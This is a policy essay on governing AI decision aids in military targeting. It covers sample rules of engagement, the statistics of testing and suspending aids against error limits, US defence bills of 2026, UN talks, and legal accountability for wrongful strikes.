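> Treat an alert as a reason to warn and check, never as a sufficient reason to fire. Signal the driver with the light and then the flare, and close the barrier. Fire only if you cannot safely wait any longer and you have seen the driver do something that innocent drivers rarely do, such as going round the barrier after both warnings. You may always defend yourself against an attack you can see. Log every alert and what the car turned out to be.

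In the earlier figures, soldiers who fired on every flagged car shot 998 innocent drivers per 10,000 cars, while soldiers who held fire until a driver went round the barrier shot 10. An American commander would have to present this rule as guidance on judging hostile intent, because no supplemental measure can remove the right to defend the unit. Without the words "that you can see", a soldier could treat the alert as proof of an imminent attack and skip the warnings.

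A rule for the building might read:

> Do not strike a building only because a decision aid or a database lists it as military. An analyst who has not seen the aid's score must first confirm the building's present use from a separate source no more than seven days old. If any record points to civilian use, take the building off the list until someone resolves the conflict. Only the theatre commander may lower the aid's score cut-off or waive the seven-day limit. The commander may waive the limit only for a target that poses an imminent threat. After one confirmed strike on a protected building, stop all strikes that rely on the same source.

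Under this rule, the age of the label and the analyst's note from 2019 would each have given staff a reason to hold the strike on the school in Minab. The seven-day limit is a judgement about what suits a war in which displaced families move into empty buildings. A limit of several months might be adequate for a missile silo in peacetime.

### Testing an error limit

A rule could also set an error limit, for instance that no more than 1% of approved targets may be wrong. To test it, a force would take a random sample of approvals, establish what each target really was and count the mistakes. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, each check would have a 99% chance of finding no mistake. The chance that n checks in a row find none is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 299:

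**0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495**

If 299 independent checks find no mistakes, they show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a process with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in 20. The table gives the number of checks needed for other error-rate limits and for samples that contain one or two mistakes.

| Error limit | Checks needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
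|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Even a process with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without a mistake. Allowing two mistakes in 628 checks raises its chance of passing to 39%. The organisers have to choose the size of the test before they start. If they plan 299 checks but extend the test to 473 when they find one mistake, a process with a 1% error rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

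The checks also have to be independent. A sample of 299 images of the same 30 buildings is closer to 30 checks, which can show only that the error rate is below about 10%. The result also holds only for the mix of targets in the sample. In the earlier theatre where 2% of candidates were targets, for 95% of an aid's flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 non-targets. Showing a rate that low takes 2,995 checks on non-targets alone, with no errors.

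### Why wartime data rarely qualify

In war, the attacker often never learns what a target was. Suppose investigators sample 400 strikes, identify the target in 299 of them and find no mistakes among those. If ten of the other 101 hit civilians, the error rate is 2.5%, although the identified cases seem to prove it is below 1%. The unidentified cases probably include a higher share of mistakes, because a burnt-out tank is easier to recognise from the air than a body under a collapsed house.

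At ten settled cases a week, 299 checks take 30 weeks. In that time the enemy may adapt, for example by hiding launchers in lorry parks, and the developers may update the model. The early results would then reflect conditions that no longer exist. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

Exercises avoid much of this, and organisers can have a team play a cunning enemy. The Arms Control Association reports that a defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require tests "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon office that would oversee the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

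### When to stop using an aid

Wartime data are more useful for suspending an aid than for approving one, because a few confirmed mistakes can justify suspension. Suppose a force checks 100 strikes to find out whether the error rate has risen from 1% to 5%.

| Suspend the aid after | Chance of suspension if the rate is still 1% | If it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mistakes | 26% | 96% |
| 4 mistakes | 2% | 74% |

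A stricter trigger catches more failures but also sidelines aids that are working normally.

Waiting for four mistakes makes little sense when one can kill a hundred people. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes suspending the system in comparable missions whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. The military would also have to publicly explain the system's role. The article compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. It also cites the Red Cross, which recommends re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

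One objection is that staff who lose the aid may fall back on a method that makes more mistakes. This is a serious problem for missile warning, but less so for planned strikes, most of which can wait. An enemy might also stage an incident to get a useful system switched off, so the rule would have to define what evidence counts as credible. The narrower specimen rule for buildings stops strikes that share a faulty source and leaves the rest of the software running. That works when investigators know which source failed, but the wider suspension is safer until they do.

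### Calls for a halt

Some groups think rules of this kind come too late. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until forces meet conditions that include using only reliable and lawfully gathered data, keeping the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and being able to trace and explain each output.

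*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) sets out the position of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. Article 36 would halt the software one step earlier, at the point where it recommends targets. It also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Under Human Rights Watch's wording, staff could arguably still use software to search images for launchers if people then built the case for each strike themselves. But Article 36's statement covers systems that "generate, identify or recommend" targets, which seems to include the yellow boxes that Maven draws.

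The case for using more AI starts from how poorly people perform. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, repeat a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. He said a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by telling friend from foe on 80% of vehicle flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Wesley and Poynton ask what is gained by making human action itself the safety standard.

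The question is fair, but these figures are not enough to answer it, because the soldier and the algorithms were tested on different tasks, neither of which involved an enemy in hiding. The share of an aid's flags that are right also depends on how common targets are. If an aid classified 98.8% of both targets and non-targets correctly, and 2% of candidates were targets, only about 63% of its flags would be right.

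Wesley and Poynton, writing mainly about autonomous weapons, want commanders to set confidence and abort thresholds and to keep an audit trail. They would apply the strictest human review where a system operates among civilians or selects people as targets. They also warn that adversaries may ignore limits that the United States accepts. That is an argument against a unilateral moratorium, but not against checking targets, because the duty to verify binds an attacker whatever the enemy does.

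Guyot and Moyes reply that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars. The evidence for their position is strongest for software that scores people. Membership of an armed group is hard to confirm even afterwards, fighters are usually a small share of the population, and no force has published a sound test of such a system. The case for a halt is much weaker for software that spots incoming missiles. A halt should also exempt software that only warns of civilians or protected buildings, because those warnings are a safeguard.

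### American policy and the bills of 2026

Official US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the House's draft defence bill, gives 2023 as the year of the directive's last update. The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not software that only helps to draw up a target list.

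Other parts of US policy moved towards more AI in 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump told the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, according to a Western press report relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). The revision reportedly says that humans initiate actions under current rules, but allows for later systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

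Members of Congress have proposed several limits.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Commanders able to supervise and stop a system; records of how it selected targets; a store of incident reports | Committee approved it in June |
| House defence bill | Directive 3000.09 extended to decision aids; a programme for reporting AI incidents | Full House had passed it by mid-October |
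| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | A second source for each target, for five years | Sent to a House committee in July |
| AI Guardrails Act | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, with a waiver | Sent to a Senate committee in March |
| HALO Act | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Introduced by June |

The two defence bills matter most because Congress passes one every year. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. A text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appears to be the compromise between the chambers. It still needed votes in both and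 the president's signature. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any provision from the earlier versions, so the requirements in the table are still only proposals. Separate bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The House's plan would do the most to regulate decision aids. It would extend the directive to software meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but warned that the hard part would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

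Much depends on the wording of the smaller bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) accepts any second source "not exclusively generated" by AI, so a partly AI-written intelligence summary could qualify. It does not define an AI-enabled system, so it is unclear whether the rule covers every strike planned with Maven. The Pentagon would have to report how often the new procedures prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many mistakes they caught, so its reports would show the drawbacks of verification without the benefits.

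The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would let the defence secretary waive the ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only for a system whose error rate does not exceed the "documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. If that human rate were 5%, 59 error-free checks would support the waiver, and if it were 1%, 299 would. Someone would first have to document the human rate. The Senate's defence bill includes a similar ban without the waiver.

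The US Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) defines an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". A planner who picks a school because a database lists it as a barracks still intends to hit that building. The definition might therefore leave out the kind of mistake US forces made in Minab.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds wider gaps in the Senate bills. None specifies how much time or independence a reviewer needs or limits the pace of AI-assisted operations. The bills do not systematically require an assessment of civilian harm before a force starts using a system. Most of the monitoring they propose would record technical failures rather than harm to civilians, so a force could comply fully without knowing how many of its approved targets were wrong.

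### Talks at the United Nations

No UN agreement sets an evidence threshold or an error limit for decision aids. States held informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, as the General Assembly had called for, but the talks could not bind anyone. Human Rights Watch complains that the declarations states have adopted elsewhere refer vaguely to "responsibility", which risks obscuring existing legal duties.

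Talks on autonomous weapons are much older. The advocacy group Article 36 urged states to start negotiating a treaty at the 2026 review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Such a treaty might not cover decision aids.

Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give them no special treatment. They think the similarities and differences between decision aids and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, so the choice depends on political will. They recommend that states consider a separate process, draw on what the autonomous weapons talks have worked out about human oversight and accountability, and fund research on the gaps. These cautious recommendations would not restrict any system already in use.

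### Who answers for a mistake

A soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Even a careless belief can therefore be a defence, although judges may doubt that a wildly unreasonable one was honest. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, and in its courts martial a mistake must be reasonable as well as honest to be a defence to many offences.

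A decision aid can make a mistake easier to excuse, because an officer who followed an approved procedure and saw a score of 95 will often seem reasonable. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), says Congress is responding to a concern that autonomous systems might kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". A decision aid keeps a person in that role, but the person may be blameless. The HALO Act would name an accountable commander, so investigators would know whom to question, but a court would still need proof of intent or negligence to convict.

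The state may be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land war makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and Additional Protocol I repeats the rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake over a target puts the state in breach. Responsibility is clearer under the duty to verify, because a state breaches that duty by omitting a feasible check, whatever its officers believed. States also sometimes pay compensation without admitting liability, as the United States did in a 1996 settlement that gave $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

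A known error rate makes some wrongful deaths foreseeable, but it does not automatically make anyone a criminal. With a 1% error rate, a campaign of 1,000 strikes will include ten mistakes on average and is almost certain to include at least one. The general who approves the campaign knows this, but the officer who approves a single strike still has good reason to think the target is lawful. The Rome Statute's test is whether a person knew that a consequence would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a 1% chance falls far short of that. The general's knowledge comes closer to meeting the test, but the crime of attacking civilians requires an attack directed at them, and the general meant each strike to hit a lawful target.

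The error rate matters more where a court accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. International judges accepted it for attacks on civilians when they convicted Stanislav Galić, Dragomir Milošević's predecessor as commander of Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Whether a risk is justified depends largely on what the attacker could have done to reduce it. Suppose a headquarters knows that 18% of its ten-year-old labels are wrong, and that half an hour of checking per target would catch nine in ten of those errors. A commander who skipped the check to save time could not claim that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable, and would struggle to show that the risk was justified.

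This gives a force a reason not to measure its error rate, since officers who have never seen a figure can more easily say they trusted the system. A rule of engagement could remove that advantage by barring any aid that lacks a current test result for the theatre. An officer who used an untested aid would then be breaking the rules even if no one had measured its error rate.
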